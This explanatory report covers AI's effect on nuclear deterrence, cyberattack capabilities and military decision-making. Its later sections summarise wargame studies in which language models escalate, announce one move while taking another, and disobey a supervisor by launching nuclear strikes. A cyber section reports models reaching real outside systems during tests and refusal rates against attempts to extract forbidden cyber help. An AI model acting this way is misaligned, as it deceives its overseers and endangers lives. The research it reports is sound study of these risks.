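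The defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks, driving faster or, in a war, shooting down satellites. Lalwani and Winter-Levy emphasise that most of this doesn't require advanced AI. But the attacker can respond as well. In a 2017 exchange in *International Security*, Green and Long accuse more optimistic scholars of the "fallacy of the last move", which means ending the analysis just after the defender responds. They suggest that radar could direct other sensors to a suspected launcher, including ones that measure many separate colours of light and might tell a real vehicle from a decoy.

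Mobile launchers therefore look more vulnerable than submarines, but a state can reduce the danger by sending out more launchers and decoys before an attack begins.

### Disabling the command network

An attacker that cannot find every weapon might try to stop the order to use them. According to Lalwani, the American nuclear command network contains more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a launch, ground radars, command posts and radio links. AI could help an attacker track mobile and airborne command posts, but it would not help against a bunker 700 metres underground, because the attacker may already know where the bunker is and its depth can protect it even from a direct nuclear hit.

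Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference and the hardest to assess. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that nobody can hack the weapons directly because they are not on a network, though an attacker might break into the systems that transmit launch orders. AI's growing skill at finding software flaws makes such a break-in more likely. But the attacker cannot test its software on the real target, because a test could look like the start of a nuclear war. It would have to practise on a copy built from incomplete knowledge of one of the enemy's most secret systems.

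Even a completely successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to have been destroyed. A cyberattack would therefore be most useful for gaining a few minutes or hours to hunt the remaining launchers.

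### Why interceptors fail

A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defence must detect the launch, predict the path of a warhead moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit it. Current American interceptors try to hit the warhead in space, where no air slows anything down, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can therefore surround each warhead with cheap decoys.

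AI could look for small differences in heat or radar echo between warheads and decoys. But it needs good data on enemy decoys to learn these differences, and the enemy tries to keep that data secret. Winter-Levy adds that a rival could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data.

Missile defence is also limited by the number of interceptors. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the US total at 44, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If misses are independent, four interceptors fired at the same warhead have about a 4% chance (0.45⁴) of all missing. At four per warhead, the 44 interceptors could cover eleven warheads, with only about a 63% chance of stopping them all. Defending against a submarine with 200 warheads would take 800 interceptors, and on average eight warheads would still get through. The results could be worse in practice, because a decoy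 that fools the first interceptor will probably fool the next three.

The defence could instead hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any decoys. The missile is slower and very bright at that stage, but its engines burn for only a few minutes, so the interceptor has to be close by. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth constantly, so at any moment most of them are too far away. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. A modern missile with a faster-burning engine would require many times more.

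States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that Winter-Levy says can supposedly travel thousands of miles. O'Connor reports that President Putin said in July 2026 that work on it was in its "final stage". A desperate state could also try to smuggle in a bomb.

### The case for a disarming strike in the 2030s

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been cost. He says an attacker must, at the same time, prevent the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks each of these is physically possible and that AI could make the necessary equipment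 affordable.

In his longer essay, Pimpale sets the attack between 2032 and 2038. He assumes that AI keeps improving at about its recent pace, that either the United States or China gains a significant lead, and that AI can do most programming and almost all routine office work. The scenario doesn't require superintelligence or better robots. He examines whether such an attack would be technically feasible, not whether a government would order it.

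He thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be most likely to succeed. Most nuclear weapons would then be in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons that the attacker has already located, and only a few submarines would be at sea, as in the easier column of the table above. Missiles fired from near the target country's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, but its leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response.

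Satellites would search for the submarines. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a faint wake on the surface that radar can detect, and Pimpale says lasers could find even a stationary one at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow it. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands more on the ground would shoot down the missiles that survived. Very accurate weapons could have much smaller warheads, which by his estimate would reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make the attack easier for leaders to contemplate. He estimates that a state could do all this two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI.

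Progress in AI so far supports Pimpale's assumptions. He expected models to handle software tasks that take a person several days in the early 2030s, but the best public models can already complete tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. If his argument fails, the reason will probably be sensors, factories or the rival's response.

It is doubtful that satellites could reliably find missile submarines. Sanchez found that space-based sensors do not improve detection of them. CSIS, a Washington think tank, traces the 200-metre figure for laser detection to a helicopter-mounted US Navy system for finding mines. A satellite would have to match that system from hundreds of kilometres up, using light that must travel through the water twice, down and back.

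Pimpale's cost example also assumes a hundredfold price reduction, while his article forecasts a tenfold one. He imagines a $10 million interceptor facing a $1 million missile. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000, shooting down missiles would become cheaper than building them. A tenfold reduction would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, and firing four at one missile would still cost $4 million.

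Even a tenfold fall in costs may be too much to expect. Pimpale cites two space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, that spend 31% to 51% of their money on making and launching their products and the rest on research and overheads. If AI did all of the research and office work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. Pimpale replies that much of the manufacturing bill is really for paperwork, testing and design by suppliers. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. This is a fair point about equipment made in small numbers, but a state ordering 100,000 interceptors would already spread the design costs thinly, leaving materials, factory work and launches as a larger share of the bill.

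A cheaper system might still be useful against a weakened enemy. If stopping one missile takes 1,600 interceptors in orbit, 100,000 could stop about 60 missiles launched together from the same region. That might be enough to stop the missiles from a few surviving submarines, but it would not be enough if Russia or China launched most of its land-based missiles on warning.

The plan also depends on secrecy. A peacetime strike works because the enemy has left its trucks in their garrisons and most of its submarines in port. If the enemy sees tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit, it can send the trucks and submarines out. Pimpale suggests disguising the weapons as something else, such as data centres in space, but admits that a spy could expose the scheme. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome, its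 planned missile shield, was three years, long enough for a rival to build more warheads or sabotage the project.

Pimpale answers that the leader in AI could develop new countermeasures faster than its rival. This argument is more convincing for some rivals than others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use it to protect its weapons. Russia has a much larger arsenal than China but little AI of its own, so over time it might have more trouble keeping up. The smaller nuclear powers would have even more trouble.

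### Would a leader trust the system?

Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials announced that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have good reasons to doubt this. A navy would need about 300 independent tests without a miss to be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than one submarine in a hundred. It could test the system on its own submarines, but these would not use the enemy's newest decoys. And no test could show that hundreds of weapons would hit submarines, trucks and silos at the right moment while the enemy was trying to respond.

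Some strategists would accept less than certainty and favour "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a state able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. Winter-Levy says this has long been US government policy, though most academics who study the subject disagree with it. China has about 600 warheads, so an attack that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30. Few leaders would start a war on those terms, but one who believed that a nuclear war was about to begin anyway might.

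Political restraint matters too. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. American leaders did not want another war or expect the public to support one.

### How fear could do harm on its own

A state could react before it has proof that its weapons are vulnerable. It could build more warheads, and its rival would then need to decide whether they were meant for retaliation or for a first strike. It could also adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles when sensors report an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion. This protects missiles in silos but leaves only minutes to discover a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

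Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government that fears an attack on its command network might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically. Either step would make retaliation more certain, but would also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Winter-Levy adds that missile trucks that drive faster to avoid detection by satellites will have more accidents.

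These reactions could begin years before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. A rival can count new satellites and interceptors and prepare for them, but it would have to guess at an improvement in sonar software.

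## How does AI change conventional and cyber attack, and who can carry them out?

Even if nuclear arsenals stay safe, AI could change wars fought with other weapons. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It advises the US military to use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience", one for each contest.

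### Quantity against quality

A country that wants 950 aircraft in the air at once normally needs at least 950 trained pilots. If AI let one person supervise ten drones, 95 people would be enough. Large fleets would be much cheaper, which would be a problem for Western armed forces that have relied on a small number of very expensive weapons.

ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes an example from the RAND study in which 300 superior jets fight 950 cheaper drones and lose. The result comes from a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War:

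*fighting strength = quality × number²*

Quality here means how fast each aircraft destroys enemy aircraft. The advantage in numbers is squared because the larger side fires more and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The drones outnumber the jets by 3.2 to one, and 3.2 squared is about 10, so each jet would have to be more than ten times as good as a drone for the jets to win. If each jet were five times as good, the drones would win with about 670 left.

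This assumes that every drone can reach the jets and shoot at them. If the battle broke up into duels, each side's strength would rise only in proportion to its numbers, and jets slightly more than three times as good as the drones would win. Cheap drones also tend to have a short range. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have to carry many of them across an ocean before using them.

Ukraine is the best test so far of what large numbers of drones can do. The Republic of Agora (2025) traces military drones to the end of the First World War but describes their use in Ukraine as "a change in quantity that became a change in quality". Ukrainian officials say the country made more than two million drones in 2024. Drones that cost a few hundred dollars have destroyed tanks worth millions. But Russia has huge numbers of drones too, and the front has moved slowly, so drones have done more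 to stop attacks than to win the war for either side.

AI accounts for only part of these drones' success. People still steer most of them by radio, which the enemy can jam. Some carry image-recognition software that keeps them on target for the last few hundred metres after the radio link fails. This software is narrow AI, not a frontier model. If it raised the share of drones that hit from 20% to 70%, an army would need about 1.4 drones per hit instead of five. But both armies also steer drones through long fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed and need no AI.

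### Hiding against finding

As in the hunt for submarines and missile trucks, AI helps the searching side sort through its data. It also helps the hiding side produce convincing fakes, such as false radio traffic or decoys that move like real units. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) illustrates the idea with the film *WarGames*, in which a computer fills the screens of an American command centre with Soviet missiles that don't exist. Edward Geist, one of Burdette's co-authors, expects AI to thicken the fog of war.

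Suppose an army hides 10 real missile launchers among 90 decoys, and the enemy's software classifies each object correctly 90% of the time. The software will identify 9 real launchers and 9 decoys as targets, so the enemy will waste half its missiles. Raising the accuracy to 99% reduces the decoys targeted to about 1, but the army can bring that number back to 9 by putting out ten times as many decoys. Whether hiding works therefore depends largely on whether a good decoy costs much less than the missile it attracts.

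The war in Ukraine offers evidence that surprise attacks have become harder but are still possible. Near the front, so many drones are watching that vehicles can rarely move unseen. Yet in August 2024 Ukraine assembled enough troops to surprise Russia with an invasion of its Kursk region. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid 117 attack drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bases that held nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit up to 20 and destroyed about half of those. Ukraine's security service said AI kept some of the drones on course when they lost contact with their pilots, but the surprise came from hiding them in ordinary trucks.

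That raid also bears on nuclear deterrence, because a country without nuclear weapons used cheap drones to damage part of Russia's bomber force, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

### Central or local command

Under mission command, a commander sets the goal and lets junior officers decide how to reach it. AI could push armies towards or away from this approach. A headquarters with good AI can follow thousands of units at once, which makes central control more tempting. But the same software on a lieutenant's tablet gives a small unit the kind of analysis that once took a large staff.

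Burdette and colleagues favour mission command, and CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* gives a good reason to. China plans to disrupt American decision-making with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes, and a large central staff is an obvious target. CSIS recommends smaller command teams that use AI to cut the time for some decisions from days to minutes. In an illustrative scene from *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a Ukrainian officer uses AI to spot a likely artillery position and requests a strike through DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield information system, while analysts at headquarters are still studying the wider picture. Local AI could save time this way, but it could also let a small unit act on a mistake before headquarters can catch it.

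### General-purpose AI in the war with Iran

American commanders also used a frontier model in the 2026 war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude during the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury. It accessed Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. The two conclude that AI is now central to how the United States fights.

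Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video, a job for narrow image recognition. A general model is suited to the work around those images, such as summarising reports, combining information from different sources and comparing options. It is hard to say how much Claude added to what Maven's narrower software, the staff and the aircraft could already do. The United States would have had overwhelming air power over Iran without Claude, so its success in striking targets is weak evidence for the value of a frontier model.

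The war is also a weak test of RAND's advice on command. Central Command is the kind of large regional headquarters that CSIS considers vulnerable, but Iran was much less able than China would be to cut it off from its forces. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, writes that AI-enabled command systems and cheap, partly autonomous drones are reshaping war in Ukraine and the Middle East. So far, frontier AI has contributed little to the drones and somewhat more to the command systems.

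### What the newest models can do to a computer network

General-purpose models have made the clearest difference in cyberattack, because it consists largely of programming and problem-solving. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the British government institute's hardest test yet, a simulated company network with strong security controls called Zero Energy. In earlier tests of this kind, the institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but this time it left none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the test took five months to build and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Two OpenAI models broke in every time they completed a run.

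| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. Those conditions were favourable, though. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that automated controls protected the network but no security team was watching it. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, like that of an attacker who has a foothold but no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so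 the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

The most important of these limits is probably the lack of a security team, because an attack that takes 15 hours gives alert defenders plenty of time to notice it. Even so, the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be able to do more than the test required. Both Astra models did original security research, which the institute had not previously seen models do in its tests.

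Progress has been very fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier simulated network with a planted attack route. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to the AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees these skills increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, developers can't easily make a model much better at programming without also making it better at hacking.

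Some targets are still too hard for frontier models. The security company Irregular, which tests models on real software and hardware, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved none in the hardest category.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

An AI model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's maintainers. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily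 limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no wave of attacks on real sites.

This case favours defenders, since one fix can protect every site that installs it. But five days is short, and owners of neglected websites may not install a fix for months. Even if 95% of a million vulnerable sites installed it promptly, attackers could still target the other 50,000.

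David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks AI currently favours attackers. He builds on security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let an AI agent try things and accept that some will fail, but a hospital that lets an agent change its systems has to be sure it won't shut down something a patient needs.

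The figures from autumn 2026 partly support him. At the start of November, officials had seen a surge in flaws being found and fixed, but no matching rise in their exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The Linux kernel alone had received more than a thousand patches in one month. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). None of the weaknesses were new, but AI had made it faster and cheaper to attack organisations that had neglected basic security.

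RAND's emphasis on cyber resilience makes sense whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A resilient organisation expects some intruders to get in, limits how far they can go and can keep working while it repairs the damage. For a military, that might mean practising how to move supplies when its logistics software is down.

### Can small states and private groups now do what large states could?

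Poor states and criminal groups could already do a lot of damage with cyber attacks. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. In 2021 a criminal group's attack led to the shutdown of the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. But neither attack forced a government to change its policy. A strategic attack would have to disrupt many important systems at once and keep them down, which takes many skilled people.

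In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that this shortage of experts is the main reason cyberattacks have rarely had strategic effects, and that AI will ease it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking a thousand networks once each would cost $168,000 in model use, which almost any state and many criminal groups could afford. If only 1% of the attempts worked against real defences, each success would cost $16,800. But failed attempts could alert the targets, and money wouldn't buy the detailed knowledge needed to damage a particular power station.

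Getting access to the best models is a further obstacle, though a temporary one. OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under its definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the safeguarded GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI can suspend an account before then, and getting one answer is much easier than getting help with a whole attack.

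Nobody can suspend the user of an open-weight model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that these models are about four months behind the leading ones on some cyber tests and about seven months behind on The Last Ones. If that gap holds, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra will become available for anyone to download sometime between roughly March and June 2027. The AI Security Institute cautions that its earlier comparisons do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in performance. Price is not much of a barrier, since a test of the same length cost about $85 with a leading Anthropic model and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

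States and companies can also narrow the gap through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that rivals don't have to break into any Pentagon system to copy the abilities of the public models the Pentagon relies on.

Large states will keep important advantages. They can run far more agents at once, and they have spies who can learn how a target works and armed forces that can exploit the confusion after an attack. Cheap AI is therefore more likely to help small states and criminal groups cause more disruption than to make them equal to a major power. Organisations that can't afford good security will be the most exposed. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in subsidised cyber tools and support over six months to water utilities, local governments, community banks and similar organisations, according to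 The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*.

### Biological weapons

A biological attack by a small group could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, but the evidence that AI makes one possible is weaker. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that small groups using AI had shown early signs of being able to create pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They judged that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups threaten a nation's survival, but warned that this might only reflect the current state of the technology.

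Attackers also need practical laboratory skill, which people learn mostly by doing. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack failed, partly because it lacked this skill. It killed people with a chemical weapon instead. A good AI adviser could make up for some of the missing skill by helping a novice understand why an experiment had failed, but the novice would still need materials, equipment and time, and the authorities might notice the effort to get them or the work itself. According to Pruet and colleagues, one of the main unanswered technical questions about deterrence is how far AI will lower the resources needed for cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

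### Deterring an attacker who is hard to identify

Punishment deters an attacker only if

*gain from the attack < chance of punishment × cost of punishment*

If the chance that a victim can identify and punish the attacker falls from 80% to 20%, the threatened punishment has to be four times as severe to have the same deterrent effect. A government may be unwilling to threaten a punishment that severe, especially when it might punish the wrong country.

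Identifying an attacker can take years. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and some commentators suspected Iraq. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was an American scientist at an army laboratory. Early retaliation against a foreign state would have been a serious mistake.

AI could make cyberattacks harder to trace. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits, such as the tools it prefers. Those habits reveal less when many groups use the same open-weight models and attack software, as the NCSC has started to see. But AI can also help investigators compare huge amounts of data, and governments can still learn who was responsible from spies or intercepted messages.

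An intrusion may be accidental. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests. If a model reached a Chinese or Russian military network this way during a crisis, the country targeted could correctly trace the intrusion to an American company but wrongly conclude that the US government had ordered it.

Identifying an attacker isn't always enough to deter it. A state has cities, bases and an economy that others can threaten, but a small group may have almost nothing to retaliate against, and some of its members may be willing to die. Generous and colleagues add that an AI system acting outside human control might be impossible to threaten at all. Against such attackers, governments have to rely more on denial. Generous and colleagues suggest stocking and distributing medical countermeasures in advance, putting safeguards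 on AI models and making it harder for dangerous groups to get what they need. However, they consider model safeguards brittle and note that governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise.

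## Does AI advice make a crisis more likely to escalate?

An AI model could influence a nuclear crisis without having the authority to launch weapons, by summarising the warnings, predicting the enemy's next move and drafting the list of possible responses. The American military has already moved some way in this direction. It used Claude in the war with Iran, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that xAI has agreed to let it use the Grok model in classified systems. Whether such advice makes war more likely depends on what the models recommend and how much time people have to question it.

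### What happens to the time AI saves

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge a Soviet satellite warning of five incoming American missiles. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov reported a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, the system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. He later said he had been far from certain.

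A good AI system might have helped him by checking within seconds whether sunlight on the clouds could explain the signal and whether radar confirmed it. If AI cut the time officers need to assess a warning from ten minutes to two, leaders would have eight more minutes to look for other evidence or call the other side. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, cite this as a reason some scholars expect AI to make crises more stable.

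Those eight minutes help only if leaders use them to think. Armed forces that can respond faster may plan to respond faster, and then their rivals have to hurry too. At a meeting of more than 60 experts in February 2026, one panellist argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels slow leaders down and restrain them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises the meeting, contrasts this view with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, which treats military adoption of AI as a race. AI can also give leaders more to read, which uses up the time it saves. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots.

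Better warning systems could also make the remaining false alarms harder to doubt. Suppose a system gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, while a real attack comes on one day in a million. Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, and officers learn to be sceptical. If AI removes 99% of the false alarms, they come about once every 274 years, and roughly one alarm in eleven is real. The next alarm is still probably false, but the officers on duty will probably never have seen a false one. Engineers also can't train the system on real nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none.

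### What models do in simulated crises

Researchers have tested AI advice by having models play national leaders in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first such experiments, with five models. Each simulation lasted 14 days, and the models chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A 2025 experiment with twelve newer models had similar results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that these models deceived others without being told to, that better reasoning did not help, and that some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching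 nuclear strikes.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives much more detail about how models behave over a long crisis. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they would do. Each then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, which could differ from what it had announced. Occasionally, a random accident made a nuclear-level action more extreme, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

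Payne counted at least tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games and threats against cities in 76%. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated a less extreme choice.

The models also misled each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time overall, and it sometimes went further at every level.

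In about 650 decisions, the models never chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Opponents responded to nuclear threats and strikes by reducing their own level of escalation only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior varied most from game to game. It reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. This suggests that an AI adviser that seems cautious in a slow crisis could become reckless when the crisis is described as the last chance to act. But the games with deadlines also had different and often more frightening scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

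### How much the results depend on the test

Payne's rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. In one scenario he told them that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In another, they would lose their allies if they backed down. On each turn the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with a big enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not count against the winner. A human player who only wanted to win might also have made few concessions.

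The 95% figure may be too high as well. It includes every action above the first tactical strike on Payne's scale, but two of those actions are only threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three cases where a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so some of the games he counts may have involved no nuclear strike.

Models look much more restrained in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a test by CSIS and the company Scale AI. The researchers gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending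 on the model.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from the rules.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used an even more extreme test. It presented nine models with the last turn of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch was certain to win. All three studies tested GPT-5.2, so the differences in its behaviour come from the tests.

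| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear state through a long crisis | 64% of games (may include threats only) |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a game that a launch is certain to win | 93% to 100% of runs |

These figures are evidence that small changes can alter a model's advice, but none is a good estimate of what GPT-5.2 would advise a real president. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times and got the same answer every time on only 43% of them. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted to threaten nuclear war could keep asking until the model recommended it.

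The language a model works in can also change how often it launches. In an evenly balanced game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. In a game it was already winning, it launched 40% of the time in English. Adding an instruction to write out its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese to the same English prompt resulted in a rate of 37%. Touchent found that Claude was much less likely to launch when its reasoning included moral objections, which were not in the prompt. Several other models, including GPT-5.2, launched almost every time in any language.

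The advice also varies with the countries involved. In the CSIS test, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, but an informal test with newer models is harder to explain that way. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the other side was American, but struck 27 times when it was Chinese. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so the result may not apply even to closely related models.

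Some wargames also use a model as the umpire, which decides what each move achieves. A model could then both recommend a bold strike and rule that it worked. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists escalation caused by such rulings as one of five ways these games can mislead, and argues that no government should base plans on the games without a safety case that others can audit.

### Are the models more aggressive than people?

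Researchers can't attribute escalation to AI without knowing what people would have done in its place. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. This is useful evidence, but those models are now several generations old. Jensen and colleagues tested newer models but didn't compare them with people, partly because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a large group.

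Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models reveal how models behave but very little about human leaders. They suggest that models escalate because they learn from what strategists publish, and strategists have written far more about making threats than about accepting a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private. If this explanation is right, training a model on more writing about how to end wars should make it more restrained, which developers could test. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two nuclear states with a border dispute and concluded that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

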